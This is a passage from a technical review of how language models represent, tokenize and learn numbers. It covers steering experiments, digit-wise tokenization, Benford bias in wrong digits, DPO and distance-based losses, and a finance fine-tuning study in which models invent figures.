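β was 0.54 for Pythia 2.8B, 0.58 for GPT-2 Large, 0.83 for Llama 2 7B, 1.05 for Mistral 7B and 1.33 for Llama 3.2 1B. These values are all far closer to a logarithmic scale than to a linear one, and these models kept the numbers nearly in order, with rank correlations of at least 0.93. Llama 3.1 8B had a β of 1.14 but a rank correlation of only 0.41. With partial least squares, β ranged from 1.15 to 14.9, because that method fits its line to the true values and can stretch the spacing between numbers. The directions used to steer Popper's birth year could therefore hide compression.

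In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) found similar compression in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B for numbers from 1 to 1,000. The compression isn't just a side effect of larger numbers having more digits. In the two models examined most closely, differences in log size accounted for 55 to 63 percent of the variation in distances between activations, while differences in digit count accounted for only 8 to 15 percent.

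Compression partly explains the Zittau result, since equal steps on a logarithmic scale multiply a number instead of adding to it. But the steps are uneven even on that scale. The first step multiplies the population by 250, while the whole range of negative doses divides it by only 3.3.

A logarithmic scale explains almost nothing about the Popper result, because 2000 is only 11 percent larger than 1800 and years in that range would be almost evenly spaced. AlQuabeh and colleagues reported a β of 0.50 for real birth years in Llama 3.1 8B, but they calculated it from four groups of people. For real population figures, the ordering was too poor for β to mean much.

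### A rough size and exact digits

*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) proposes that models represent a number digit by digit. A model may hold the number's rough size separately. If so, fine-tuning could teach the size but not the digits, which would lead to errors like Gemini's answer of 912 donors instead of 578.

Several results fit this explanation. In Modell's work, Llama 2 most clearly represents the features that separate one decade from another. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) estimated the sizes of written numbers from activations, following earlier work in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024). The median error for Mistral 7B was 2.3 percent on simple artificial sentences and 19 percent on scientific papers. For a year around 1900, even a 2.3 percent error is about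 44 years. The estimates were useless for deciding which of two numbers was larger when they differed by less than about 15 percent.

Steering also has side effects that suggest a general scale from small to large. In Llama 2 7B, pushing along the direction for one property moved the answers for other properties almost as consistently as those for the target property, with average rank correlations of 0.53 and 0.65 respectively. In the 13B model, the correlations were 0.58 and 0.85, so its directions seem more specific. Some side effects are reasonable, since a person born later should usually die later.

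Steering the size seems to change the last digit of the year too. Popper was born in 1902, and of the 26 different wrong years that the steered model gave for him, three end in 2, about as many as chance would produce. The simplest version of the explanation predicts instead that the last digit would stay the same, so that 1902 might become 1932 or 1952.

The jumps could also come from the way researchers steer. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B small sums about people's ages and found that the activations for successive ages lie along a curve. Steering in a straight line from one age to another made the model's answers jump between distant ages, while steering along the curve moved them through the neighboring ages in order. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a related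 problem when steering a model's predictions from an average of 300 to an average of 500. Steering in a straight line reached 500 but spread the predictions much more widely, while following the curve kept the spread about the same.

So a model may represent finer differences in value than steering along a straight line can produce. The ages are weak evidence about stored facts, though, because the model calculated them from the prompt and the researchers steered at layer 28 of 32, where the model may already have been choosing between tokens.

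Heinzerling and Inui think a single direction is probably too simple, since the model represents birth years along several. Steering along one leaves the others at their values for someone born in 1902. The underlying change may also be smoother than it appears from the answers. If the model always writes the most probable year, 1910 could become steadily more likely without ever overtaking 1902. Vilhelmsson Emneby and colleagues avoided this problem by averaging over probabilities and still missed by about 25 years, so always writing the most probable year can't be the whole explanation.

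A poor estimate from activations doesn't prove that the information is missing either. On numerical series, Piskorz and colleagues recovered fairly precise estimates of the next number before the model had written any of its digits. An orderly number scale may also not be the one the model uses. Cacioli found the most orderly scale in later layers, but pushing along it at layer 23 of Llama 3 affected comparisons only 1.2 times as much as pushing in a random direction. At layer 5, where the scale was less orderly, the ratio was 4.1.

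All the birth-year steering experiments use open models with at most 13 billion weights, so more capable models may allow finer control. Steering also makes no lasting change to the facts stored in the model. It moves an activation along a scale the model learned in pretraining, whereas fine-tuning has to change the weights so that the name alone produces the right value.

Researchers could test the two-part explanation more directly by fine-tuning an open model on invented quantities and examining its activations when it gets one wrong. Suppose the correct quantity is 578 and the model writes 912. If its activations indicate a value close to 578, the model has learned the quantity's approximate size but lost the exact digits. If they indicate about 900, it probably never retrieved the right quantity.

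## Tokens, embeddings and the choice of each digit

If a model can learn a quantity's approximate size but lose its exact digits, the way it splits numbers into tokens may be part of the reason. How a model splits numbers clearly affects its arithmetic, and researchers have learned a good deal about how models represent digits. The link to numerical facts is only an inference, because nobody appears to have changed how a model splits numbers and then measured how well it learns numerical facts or how well they can be edited.

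### Three ways to split a number

A tokenizer is a program that cuts text into tokens. The table shows how three rules would cut 173,026 and 1,730,260 if the numbers are written without commas.

| Rule | 173026 | 1730260 |
|---|---|---|
| Single digits | 1 · 7 · 3 · 0 · 2 · 6 | 1 · 7 · 3 · 0 · 2 · 6 · 0 |
| Groups of three from the left | 173 · 026 | 173 · 026 · 0 |
| Groups of three from the right | 173 · 026 | 1 · 730 · 260 |

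When digits are grouped in threes from the left, 173026 and 1730260 both start with the tokens 173 and 026, although the second number is ten times the first. The token 173 stands for 173 thousand in the first number and 1.73 million in the second. The first token is worth its face value times 10<sup>k</sup>, where k is the number of digits that follow it. If a model writing the second number gets 173 and 026 right but leaves out the final 0, its answer will be wrong by a factor of ten.

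Single-digit tokens are just as ambiguous, since the leading 1 is worth a hundred thousand in one number and a million in the other. Grouping digits in threes from the right reduces the ambiguity, because k, the number of digits after the token, is then always a multiple of three. The token 173 can begin 173 thousand or 173 million, but not 1.73 million. However, the model has to determine the number's length earlier, because it must start 1,730,260 with the token 1.

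Commas also change the tokens. A tokenizer that groups digits from the left splits China's money supply for July 2024, written as 3033060.78, into 303, 306, 0, a decimal point and 78. If the number is written as 3,033,060.78, the groups before the decimal point become 3, 033 and 060. The two versions share only the decimal point and the 78, so training on one may not help much with the other. A name is usually written in much the same way wherever it appears.

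GPT-3's tokenizer used byte pair encoding, which starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most common neighboring pair in a sample of text. It had no special rule for numbers. Singh and Strouse (2024) point out in *Tokenization counts* that GPT-3 therefore had a token for 710 but none for 711. Most later developers chose a fixed rule for numbers. The table combines what Singh and Strouse, *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* and Levy and Geva's *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* report about particular models.

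| How the tokenizer splits numbers | Models |
|---|---|
| Single digits | Google's PaLM, Llama 1 and 2, Mistral 7B, Qwen |
| Groups of up to three digits | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, OpenAI's open-weight models, Llama 3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Whatever byte pair encoding produces | GPT-3, GPT-J, Claude 2.1, the 2024 version of OLMo |

None of the three covers the newest closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, or Gemini 1.5, the model that Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned. If Gemini 1.5 kept PaLM's rule of one token per digit, it had to write the donor count, 578, as three tokens.

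### Addition with misaligned groups

Early evidence that these rules matter comes from addition. Singh and Strouse couldn't change the tokenizers of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so they changed the text. Both models group digits from the left, but adding commas every three digits from the right forces them to group from the right. The test had 90 problems with numbers of seven to nine digits, and each prompt included eight worked examples. Commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6 to 97.8 percent and GPT-4's from 84.4 to 98.9 percent.

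The sum 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536 shows why the grouping matters. With groups from the right, the numbers line up:

8 · 302 · 080 plus 3 · 529 · 456 gives 11 · 831 · 536.

Each token in the answer is the sum of the two tokens in the same place. With groups from the left, they don't:

830 · 208 · 0 plus 352 · 945 · 6 gives 118 · 315 · 36.

When the answer has one more digit than the numbers being added, grouping digits from the left makes its tokens cover different decimal places from theirs. GPT-3.5 got only 8.25 percent of these problems right with digits grouped from the left. In its wrong answers, the first three digits were right and the fourth, where the second token begins, was wrong. When the answer was as long as one of the inputs, grouping from the left and from the right gave similar results.

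Singh and Strouse tested whether commas helped just because they are familiar, or because extra tokens give the model more steps in which to compute. Unusual separators such as "#" worked about as well as commas. Separators that kept the digits grouped from the left didn't help, and neither did extra spaces. The models could also fix the problem themselves if the examples showed them how to rewrite the numbers with commas before adding.

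Later work supports giving each digit its own token for arithmetic. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* cites controlled experiments in which single-digit tokens consistently gave better results. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, found the same when they trained small models from scratch. But the eight leading models they tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, added almost perfectly. Multiplication and division remained hard unless the models could reason at length, often using 5,000 to 30,000 tokens on a single calculation.

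Dates are closer to the facts at issue here. In *Date Fragments* (2025), Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao show that a tokenizer can split 20250312 into 202, 503 and 12, so no token corresponds to the year, month or day. Heavy splitting was correlated with accuracy drops of up to 10 points on uncommon dates, such as those far in the past or future. Larger models pieced the dates together in earlier layers than smaller ones did. However, the tests covered date arithmetic, format changes and dates given in context, none of which requires a model to recall when something happened.

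Recall also doesn't have the alignment problem that spoiled GPT-3.5's addition, because a model asked for a company's total assets has no other number to align with the answer. It still has to get the length right, but Gemini apparently did, since its wrong answers nearly always had the right order of magnitude. If confusion over place value caused its errors, many should have been ten times too large or too small.

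### Digits on a circle

Numbers enter and leave a model as tokens, but Levy and Geva studied how models represent them internally. They used Llama 3 8B, which has one token for each number up to 999, and Mistral 7B, which uses single digits. They concluded that both models represent each digit of a number separately.

They first examined Llama's errors in addition. When it added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. If the correct sum was 833, it was more likely to write 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80 percent of errors affected just one digit. Llama also compared pairs of numbers that differed in one digit, and got 94 percent right when they differed in the units, 97 percent in the tens and 92 percent in the hundreds. If it had compared the numbers by size, it should have been most accurate when the hundreds differed.

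Levy and Geva then trained probes, small predictors that read information from a model's activations. Each probe looked for one digit by mapping the activation to a point on a circle. The ten digits sit 36 degrees apart, with digit t at

(cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10)),

which makes 9 and 0 neighbors. The probes learned from 1,800 numbers up to 2,000, and Levy and Geva tested them on another 200. The probes got every digit right for 91 percent of the numbers with Llama and 92 percent with Mistral. Bases other than 10 mostly gave less than 20 percent, even though nothing in Llama's tokens marks 375 as a 3, a 7 and a 5.

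A probe that placed the whole number on one circle of 2,000 points was right less than 1 percent of the time. It did worse than the digit probes partly because points on that circle are only 0.18 degrees apart, while a digit probe can be off by almost 18 degrees and still pick the right digit. Levy and Geva suggest that models may benefit from storing digits separately for the same reason. A 1 percent error turns 120 into 121 if the model stores a single value, but doesn't change the number if the model stores three well-separated digits.

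The researchers tested whether the model uses these circles by changing them. They gave Llama sums such as "375 + 0 =" and rotated the tens digit halfway round its circle, which should change the 7 to a 2 and the answer to 325. The answer was exactly as intended only 10 to 15 percent of the time, depending on the digit, and was close in about half of cases. A similar change along a straight line gave the exact result less than 1 percent of the time. So the circles influence the answer, but the model probably also represents the number in other ways. One may be the directions Heinzerling and Inui found for birth years, which carry approximate size.

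In all these tests, the prompt contained the number or its parts. A recalled birth year has to come from the weights, and Levy and Geva didn't examine whether a model represents a recalled number digit by digit before writing it. If it does, its answer for a partly learned fact should often have a single wrong digit, such as 528 or 378 instead of 578. Gemini's answer of 912 has no correct digits, but one error proves little. Zhao and colleagues could test the prediction by counting how many digits their models' wrong answers shared with the right ones.

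### Repeating patterns in embeddings

The digit circles are related to a pattern in the embeddings of number tokens. Researchers take the embeddings of 0 to 999 in order and treat each component as a signal. A Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves of different lengths, shows strong repetition every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. A pattern that repeats every 2 numbers separates odd from even, and one that repeats every 10 tracks the last digit.

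Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found these periods in every system they examined, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, including word embeddings that predate modern language models. They also found the same periods in a simple count of how often each number occurs in text. People write round numbers more often than others, and that alone creates a repeating pattern.

The repeating pattern doesn't show that a model can use digits. Fu and colleagues trained several small networks on the same text and tested whether a simple probe could identify a number's last digit from its embedding. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the probe scored 85 with embeddings from a transformer, the design behind most language models. With embeddings from an LSTM, an older design, it did no better than guessing, although the LSTM's repeating pattern was stronger. A strong pattern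 means that the average embedding of numbers ending in 3 differs from the average for numbers ending in 7, but the two groups still overlap if the individual embeddings are scattered widely enough around those averages.

Fu and colleagues also changed the training text. When they replaced each number with a random one, drawn according to how common each number was, the repeating pattern survived but the last digit became unreadable. When they moved whole sequences of numbers into other texts, the digits became much harder to read. A model evidently learns about digits partly from the words around numbers.

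They also found that tokenization can shape these representations, though only in arithmetic. Models trained only on addition developed clear digit patterns when each number took several tokens. When each number was a single token, the outcome depended on the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights.

### One token for every number

If splitting numbers does harm, one remedy is to give every number a single token, as Kreitner and colleagues propose with BitTokens. The token's embedding includes 64 values that encode the number in the binary format computers use for decimals. One bit gives the sign, 11 give a power of two and 52 give a fraction. The number 578, for example, is 1.12890625 × 2<sup>9</sup>. To write a number, the model uses a separate output module that predicts all the bits at once. The format covers numbers of up to 15–17 significant digits.

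An earlier method, xVal, multiplies a single embedding by the number's value, which leaves little precision over a wide range. Another, FoNE, uses waves whose periods are powers of ten, much like the digit circles, and reads the answer off one digit at a time. Kreitner and colleagues trained small models with each method on arithmetic and ordinary web text. Models using BitTokens were almost perfect at comparisons, addition, multiplication and division. Those using FoNE learned addition but struggled with multiplication, and those using xVal did poorly throughout. Ordinary tokens worked better than all three methods for calculating averages, perhaps because a model that writes one digit at a time can work on the answer in stages.

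Even with BitTokens, training doesn't reward closeness. Kreitner and colleagues give the example of a correct answer of 7, which is 0111 in binary. An answer of 8, or 1000, gets all four bits wrong, while 3, or 0011, gets only one wrong. The penalty is therefore larger for 8, although 8 is closer to 7.

BitTokens would remove both the uncertainty about place value and the difference between 3033060.78 and 3,033,060.78, so they are a good way to test whether splitting numbers causes trouble with facts. Kreitner and colleagues haven't tested whether BitTokens help a model "memorize and recite numerical facts", and they name this as an open question.

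### Choosing a number from 1 to 30

When a model writes a number digit by digit, getting the first digit right doesn't determine the rest. Huang and Liu (2026) show this in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, where they asked Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model that writes numbers one digit at a time, to choose a number from 1 to 30. Every choice is acceptable, so the experiment tests preference and not recall.

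With one wording of the request, the model answered 17. When Huang and Liu changed one intermediate value in a feed-forward module of layer 29, just before the answer, the model answered 15. They removed the change before the model processed the first digit, which was 1 in both cases, so nothing visible in the text could explain the different second digit.

The change had affected the model's cache, where attention looks up intermediate results from earlier positions. When Huang and Liu copied all the altered cache entries into an unedited run, the model wrote 15. When they put the original entries for layers 32 and 33 back into the edited run, it wrote 17 again. So the second digit depended on both the first digit and the model's state before it wrote the first digit.

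The probability of 17 is the probability of a leading 1 times the probability of a 7 given that 1. The model was almost certain to start with 1 both before and after the change, so the shift came from the second digit. The probability of 17 fell from 59.6 to 49.2 percent, while that of 15 rose from 40.4 to 50.7 percent.

Huang and Liu measure the whole change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It splits neatly into two parts:

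D(q′, q) = D(p′, p) + Σ p′(d) × D(r′<sub>d</sub>, r<sub>d</sub>).

Here q is the distribution over the 30 numbers, p the distribution over leading digits, and r<sub>d</sub> the distribution over numbers that start with d. Primes mark the distributions after the change, and the sum runs over all leading digits. The first part is the change in the leading digit, and the second is the change in what follows it. For the switch from 17 to 15, the total was 0.0219, of which the leading digit contributed about 0.00000004, less than two millionths.

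Across 18 wordings of the request, what followed the leading digit accounted for 59.1 percent of the total change, and the probabilities of the leading digits accounted for the other 40.9 percent. These proportions varied greatly between wordings, and two of the 18 produced most of the total change. The 59.1 percent includes changes in whether the number ended after one digit. A leading 1 can be the number 1 or the start of 17, so the first token does not determine the number's length.

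Two other interventions led to the same first digit but different numbers. The unedited model again produced 17. A change in the last layer produced 24, and a change in layer 28 produced 27. With a second wording, the results were 23 and 27. The last layer affects only the next token, so the change there left the cache as it was. The change in layer 28 also altered the cache, so the model continued from the 2 in a different state. When Huang and Liu combined the layer 28 change with a further change at the second digit, the answer became 24.

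They chose these cases because they were unusual. In the switch from 17 to 15, the two numbers were almost tied beforehand, and none of the other wordings in that set produced a switch. The changes that gave 24 and 27 were very large, and the one in layer 28 was more than twice as strong as the feed-forward module's normal output. A model that has learned a fact well should favor the right digit by a much wider margin.

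But a fact that the model has only partly learned could fail in this way. Suppose that after fine-tuning, Gemini always writes 5 as the first digit of the number of donors but has learned nothing about the other two digits. If all continuations are equally likely, it will write the correct number, 578, only about once in a hundred attempts. Its other answers will be roughly the right size, but exact match will count them as wrong.

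### Why wrong digits tend to be small

When a model is unsure of a digit, it doesn't choose evenly among the ten. *Benford's Curse* traces the bias to Benford's law, which describes the leading digits of many real collections of numbers. The share of numbers that begin with digit d is

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d),

or about 30 percent for 1 and less than 5 percent for 9. The digits in a large public collection of training text followed this law closely.

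The researchers tested the models for bias with seven kinds of arithmetic problem whose correct answers contained each digit equally often. Models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, among others, still wrote small digits too often. Mistral 7B used the digit 1 more than 12 percent of the time on many tasks, instead of 10 percent. The bias was stronger in wrong answers, where the first incorrect digit closely followed Benford's law. In one simple task, Llama 3.1 8B had to identify the last number in a list and picked 1.81 instead of 8.26.

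The preference for small digits arises mostly in the feed-forward modules of the last layers. There, the strength of the neurons' preference for each digit had a correlation of 0.949 with how often the digit appeared in the training text. The researchers switched off the 0.01 percent of neurons that most strongly favored the digit 1. This corrected between 0.2 and 5 percent of all answers, depending on the model and task, but made others wrong, so overall accuracy changed by less than 1.5 points in either direction. Small-digit bias therefore causes some errors, but probably not many. The researchers don't claim to have shown that the training text causes the bias, which would require training models on altered text.

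For real facts, a preference for small leading digits is often sensible. If a model has forgotten a town's population, a number starting with 1 is a better guess than one starting with 9, because real populations follow Benford's law quite well. Invented facts may not follow it, so the preference could lose a few correct guesses there. Benford's law helps predict which wrong digit a model will write when it can't recall the right one, but it does little to explain why recall failed. The preference also can't explain why numbers are harder than names, since models guess common names too when they don't know the right one.

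### Names come in pieces too

Rare names also take several tokens, yet researchers can still edit them. In one test in *KLOD* (2026), which introduces an editing method, 77.1 percent of the new answers had more than one token. The edited model still predicted every token correctly in more than 99.5 percent of cases, though only under teacher forcing. Other editing methods have serious difficulty with answers longer than 30 tokens, according to *AnyEdit* (2025), but hardly any number is that long. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) found that longer answers harmed editing much more in models that don't generate text from left to right than in ordinary ones.

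Splitting a number doesn't add to the information in it either. A three-digit count has 900 possible values, so learning it takes 9.8 bits. A tokenizer that splits the count into single digits only divides those bits among three tokens, with 3.2 for the first digit and 3.3 for each of the others.

A digit narrows down what comes next less than a piece of a name does. Groups of up to three digits need only 1,110 different tokens, and those tokens have to represent every number in the training text. But this is the earlier explanation, based on the number of plausible answers, applied one token at a time. It would apply equally to a model that wrote each number as a single token and had to choose among 900 possible numbers.

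A few experiments on other kinds of text suggest that tokenization could still make learning slower or recall less reliable. *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, describes a 2021 experiment in which models with larger vocabularies reproduced more of their training text. The researchers guessed that shorter sequences of tokens are easier to memorize. In *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026), small models learned invented biographies alongside questions and answers about the same people. They were more accurate on the biographies when each format had its own set of tokens.

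Other results suggest that the form of the text matters less. According to *Physics of Language Models* (2025), earlier experiments found that the amount a model can store doesn't depend heavily on factors such as word length or vocabulary size. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases* (2020) compared models that wrote out the names of entities with models that represented each entity by a single vector. Raising the number of entities from one million to six million lowered accuracy by 2 points for the models that wrote out names and by 6 points for those that used single vectors. Representing each answer as one unit therefore doesn't guarantee better recall, at least for entities.

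*Broken Tokens?* (2025) tested already trained models on questions split into single characters. On questions about facts from Wikidata, accuracy fell from 81.2 to 72.2 percent for Qwen2.5 7B, from 78.6 to 60.6 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and from 73.2 to 41.0 percent for OLMo 2 7B. Models can thus recall many facts even when the question is split in an unfamiliar way, but accuracy falls much more for some models than for others. The results don't separate numbers from names, and the models had learned the facts with their normal tokens.

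None of these experiments varies how a number is split into tokens while a model learns it. Singh and Strouse's trick would make that easy to do without a new tokenizer. Researchers could teach one copy of Llama 3 a set of invented seven-digit totals with commas, a second copy the same totals without commas, and a third the totals with spaces between the digits, to imitate single-digit tokens. They could then compare how many totals each copy could write. If all three learned equally well, the grouping of digits would be an unlikely cause of the difficulty.

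The nearest thing to such a comparison so far comes from the tests on Chinese statistics, which weren't designed for it. Llama 3.1 groups digits and Qwen2.5 doesn't, but Tang and colleagues found neither model consistently easier to edit. The models also differ in size and training, and partial credit works differently for different tokens, so this result can't rule out a modest effect. The single-token birth years that Jang and colleagues taught to Pythia also leave the question open, because the colon in the prompt may explain why the model recalled them so well.

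## Preference training and the invention of figures

Preference training can push a model away from a wrong number, but it does not account for how wrong the number is. It may be better suited to teaching a model when not to give a number. There is little direct evidence on either point. The best-known experiment on training models to be more factual does not report results for numbers and names separately, and the clearest experiment on invented figures used ordinary fine-tuning rather than preference training.

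### A pair of birth years

The easiest form of preference training to analyze is direct preference optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. For a preferred answer, w, and a rejected one, l, the loss is

L = −log σ(β[log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l))]).

Here π is the probability that the model gives to a whole answer, and π₀ is the probability that a frozen copy made before training gives to the same answer. The constant β controls how far the model can drift from the copy, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1.

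Suppose the preferred answer is "Karl Popper was born in 1902", the rejected answer is "Karl Popper was born in 1903", and the model has one token per digit. The two answers have the same token probabilities up to the last digit, so these cancel, which leaves

L = −log σ(β[log(P(2 | 190)/P(3 | 190)) − log(P₀(2 | 190)/P₀(3 | 190))]).

The whole signal therefore falls on the last digit. (If the sentence went on after the year, the later words wouldn't cancel exactly, because they would follow a different digit in each answer.)

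At the start of training, the model and its copy are the same, so the expression in square brackets is zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. It would also be 0.69 if the rejected year were 1850. If β is 0.1, making the right year ten times as likely relative to the wrong one lowers the loss to 0.58, whichever of the two wrong years is used. Rafailov and colleagues show that DPO gives more weight to pairs that the model ranks the wrong way round. But that ranking depends on probabilities relative to the frozen copy, not on how far the wrong year is from the right one.

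The pair also provides little training signal about the other eight digits. A model gives every token a score before turning the scores into probabilities, and the ratio of two probabilities depends only on the difference between their scores. Training on the pair directly raises the score of 2 and lowers that of 3 by equal amounts. Suppose the last digit starts with a 20 percent chance of being 2, a 30 percent chance of being 3 and a 50 percent chance of being another digit. If the two scores each move by 1, the chance of a 2 rises to 47 percent and that of a 3 falls to 10 percent, but the other digits still share 43 percent. Ordinary fine-tuning on the correct sentence would lower the scores of all nine wrong digits.

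If the correct year is 1902 and the rejected year is 1850, the two answers first differ at the second digit. DPO then raises the probability of 9 relative to 8. It also raises the probability of the 0 and the 2 that follow relative to all their alternatives, because the rejected answer doesn't contain the prefixes "19" and "190". A distant wrong answer could therefore teach the last digit more thoroughly than a near miss. But the model can also lower the loss just by making 8 even less likely after the 1. It probably had the century right already, so it would lower the loss without learning anything about the year.

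### The same pair with cities

If the pair is "Vienna" over "Graz" and each name is one token, the algebra is the same. Vienna's score rises, Graz's falls by the same amount, and those of Salzburg and Linz are not directly affected. Names can also share their opening tokens, as two campuses of the University of Massachusetts do, and those tokens cancel too. So nothing in DPO's loss makes a number harder to teach than a name.

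A preference label leaves out more information when the answer is a number, because it doesn't record how close the wrong answer was. Digits are also shared among far more facts than names are. Lowering the probability of "3" after "190" could affect other people's birth years, while lowering the probability of "Graz" would affect fewer sentences. Over many preference pairs, these side effects may cancel out, since each digit will sometimes be the right one.

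The matched facts that Zhao and colleagues wrote for Gemini, such as 317 or 305 yellow cards, would make good DPO pairs. Training a model on them and then asking it open questions would show whether DPO teaches numbers less well than names.

### Penalties that grow with distance

Several researchers have tried to put distance into the loss of ordinary fine-tuning. The best-known method is the number token loss, from Zausinger and colleagues (2024), in *Regress, Don't Guess*. For a model with one token per digit, its main version adds

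λ Σ p(j) × |j − d|

to the cross-entropy loss, where d is the right digit, p(j) is the probability of digit j, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the right digit is 2, a 30 percent probability on 3 adds 0.3λ, and the same probability on 9 adds 2.1λ.

Another version penalizes the squared difference between the right digit and the average predicted digit. As *Beyond Token-level Supervision* (2025) points out, more than one prediction can then have the lowest penalty. If the right digit is 2, a model that splits its probability evenly between 0 and 4 has the right average and gets no penalty. *Teaching Metric Distance to Discrete Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) instead trains the model to give some probability to digits near the right one, and more to closer digits. When the right digit is 5, for example, 4 should get more probability than 2.

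The number token loss measures distance between digits, though, which can differ from distance between numbers. If the right year is 1902, the loss penalizes an 8 in place of the 9 as much as a 3 in place of the 2, although the first mistake is off by a century and the second by a year. *Using LLMs to Model the Beliefs and Preferences of Targeted Populations* (2024) describes an early method that avoided this problem by rescaling survey answers to single digits, so that each answer was one token.

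A distance penalty also changes how a model should guess. If it hasn't learned a digit and all ten are equally likely, spreading its probability evenly gives an average error of 3.3, while always writing 4 or 5 gives 2.5. The penalty therefore favors middle digits when the model doesn't know the answer, while the cross-entropy loss favors an even spread. Guesses might land closer to the true value without being exactly right more often, so tolerance scoring could show a gain where exact match showed none.

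Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *DEL*, argue against using distance at all, because digits in dates, addresses and serial numbers often act as symbols. They found only weak numerical order in how models represent single digits in the last layer, with 0 closer to 8 than to 1. Their loss concentrates probability on the right digit and treats all wrong digits alike. On seven mathematics benchmarks, it beat both the number token loss and the method that spreads credit. Their argument is convincing for serial numbers but weaker for birth years, where the numerical order of digits carries information.

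Researchers have mostly tried these losses on calculation and prediction. Zausinger and colleagues improved a small model's accuracy on a mathematics dataset, and a later version of their paper reports gains in models with up to 3 billion weights. In *HouseholdBench* (2026), adding the number token loss to fine-tuning improved predictions of households' economic behavior. None of these results shows whether a distance penalty helps a model recall a stored figure. A close estimate is useful when predicting a household's spending, but recalling Popper's birth year requires the exact number. Repeating the Gemini experiment with and without the penalty would test this directly. If the penalty worked, wrong answers such as 912 donors should move closer to 578, even when they stayed wrong.

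### Preferring the more accurate biography

Developers rarely train on pairs that differ in one digit. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, had a model write ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people. They scored each biography for accuracy, paired biographies of the same person, and used DPO to train the model to favor the more accurate one in each pair. This gives up to 45 pairs per person.

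They scored the biographies in two ways. In the first, GPT-3.5 split each biography into claims, and a smaller model checked each one against Wikipedia. The score was the share that Wikipedia supported. In one illustration, the model writes that the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951, four years too early, and calls him a flutist. Each error counts as one false claim, and the score would have been the same if the model had written 1851 instead of 1951.

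The second method needs no reference text. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, a model answered it 20 times, and the claim's score was the share of answers that matched the most common one. Answers counted as the same only if their words matched, so 1951 and 1952 counted as different answers, just as Paris and Lyon would. If the model knew a birth year only roughly and gave five neighboring years four times each, the claim would score 0.2, the same as if the five years were centuries apart.

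Both methods made models more accurate about 59 people who weren't in the training data. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama 2 7B's biographies averaged 12.2 correct and 5.2 incorrect claims. After DPO with the Wikipedia scores, they averaged 17.1 correct and 2.0 incorrect. Human raters confirmed an improvement for Llama 1, whose share of correct claims rose from 58 to 85 percent.

These people weren't in the training pairs, so the model can't have learned their birth years there. It must have become better at using facts it had already learned, or at leaving out those it hadn't. The scores reward leaving things out because dropping a doubtful claim raises the share of correct ones. After training with the scores based on repeated answers, Llama 1 went from about 26 claims per biography to 14, and correct claims fell from 13.8 to 10.6. If many of the missing claims were dates and totals, accuracy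 improved partly because the model wrote fewer numbers.

Tian and colleagues don't report results separately for years, other numbers and names, so which kind of error fell most is unknown. Sorting the claims in the existing biographies by type would answer this without new training. Counting how many birth years disappeared and how many became correct would also be useful.

Comparing whole biographies also makes the training signal less precise. Two biographies of the same person soon diverge, so little of their effect on training cancels out, and DPO favors everything in the better one, including any wrong year. *Mask-DPO* (2025) reduces this problem by training only on the correct sentences of the preferred answer and the incorrect sentences of the rejected one. But a sentence that gives the right birthplace and the wrong year still counts as incorrect, so the model learns to avoid both.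 Targeting only the wrong digits would give a much more precise signal.

### Summaries with invented revenue

Fine-tuning can also make a model write figures where none belong. Li and Liu (2026) found this in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, where they trained Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model that already follows instructions, to write about company finances. They used supervised fine-tuning on example answers, with no preference training, so the results show that ordinary fine-tuning can have this effect.

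They trained one version on about 1,000 synthetic examples of financial writing, such as summaries and lists of risks, and another on the same material plus 500 questions about finance and 2,000 calculations. They trained a third on 3,500 examples of financial writing alone, to check whether the amount of training mattered.

Each version then summarized 240 texts, 160 of them synthetic and 80 from 10-Ks, the annual reports that American companies file with regulators. Half of the texts contained absolute figures, such as sums of money. The other half contained none, though they could include percentages, so a good summary of one of these texts would contain no sums of money either.

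Li and Liu divided inventions into three kinds according to how easily software can detect them. Overt inventions are figures with a currency that aren't in the source. The next kind is an amount without a currency, which software has to compare with the source. The hardest to detect are unsupported percentages and unsupported claims about quantities, such as "maintained stable debt levels". The table gives the percentage of summaries flagged for each kind.

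| Training | Overt figure | Figure without currency | Implied quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 5.4 | 3.3 | 17.9 |
| Financial writing, 1,000 examples | 82.5 | 34.6 | 3.8 |
| Financial writing, 3,500 examples | 64.6 | 16.2 | 9.6 |
| Financial writing, questions and calculations | 90.8 | 45.8 | 13.3 |

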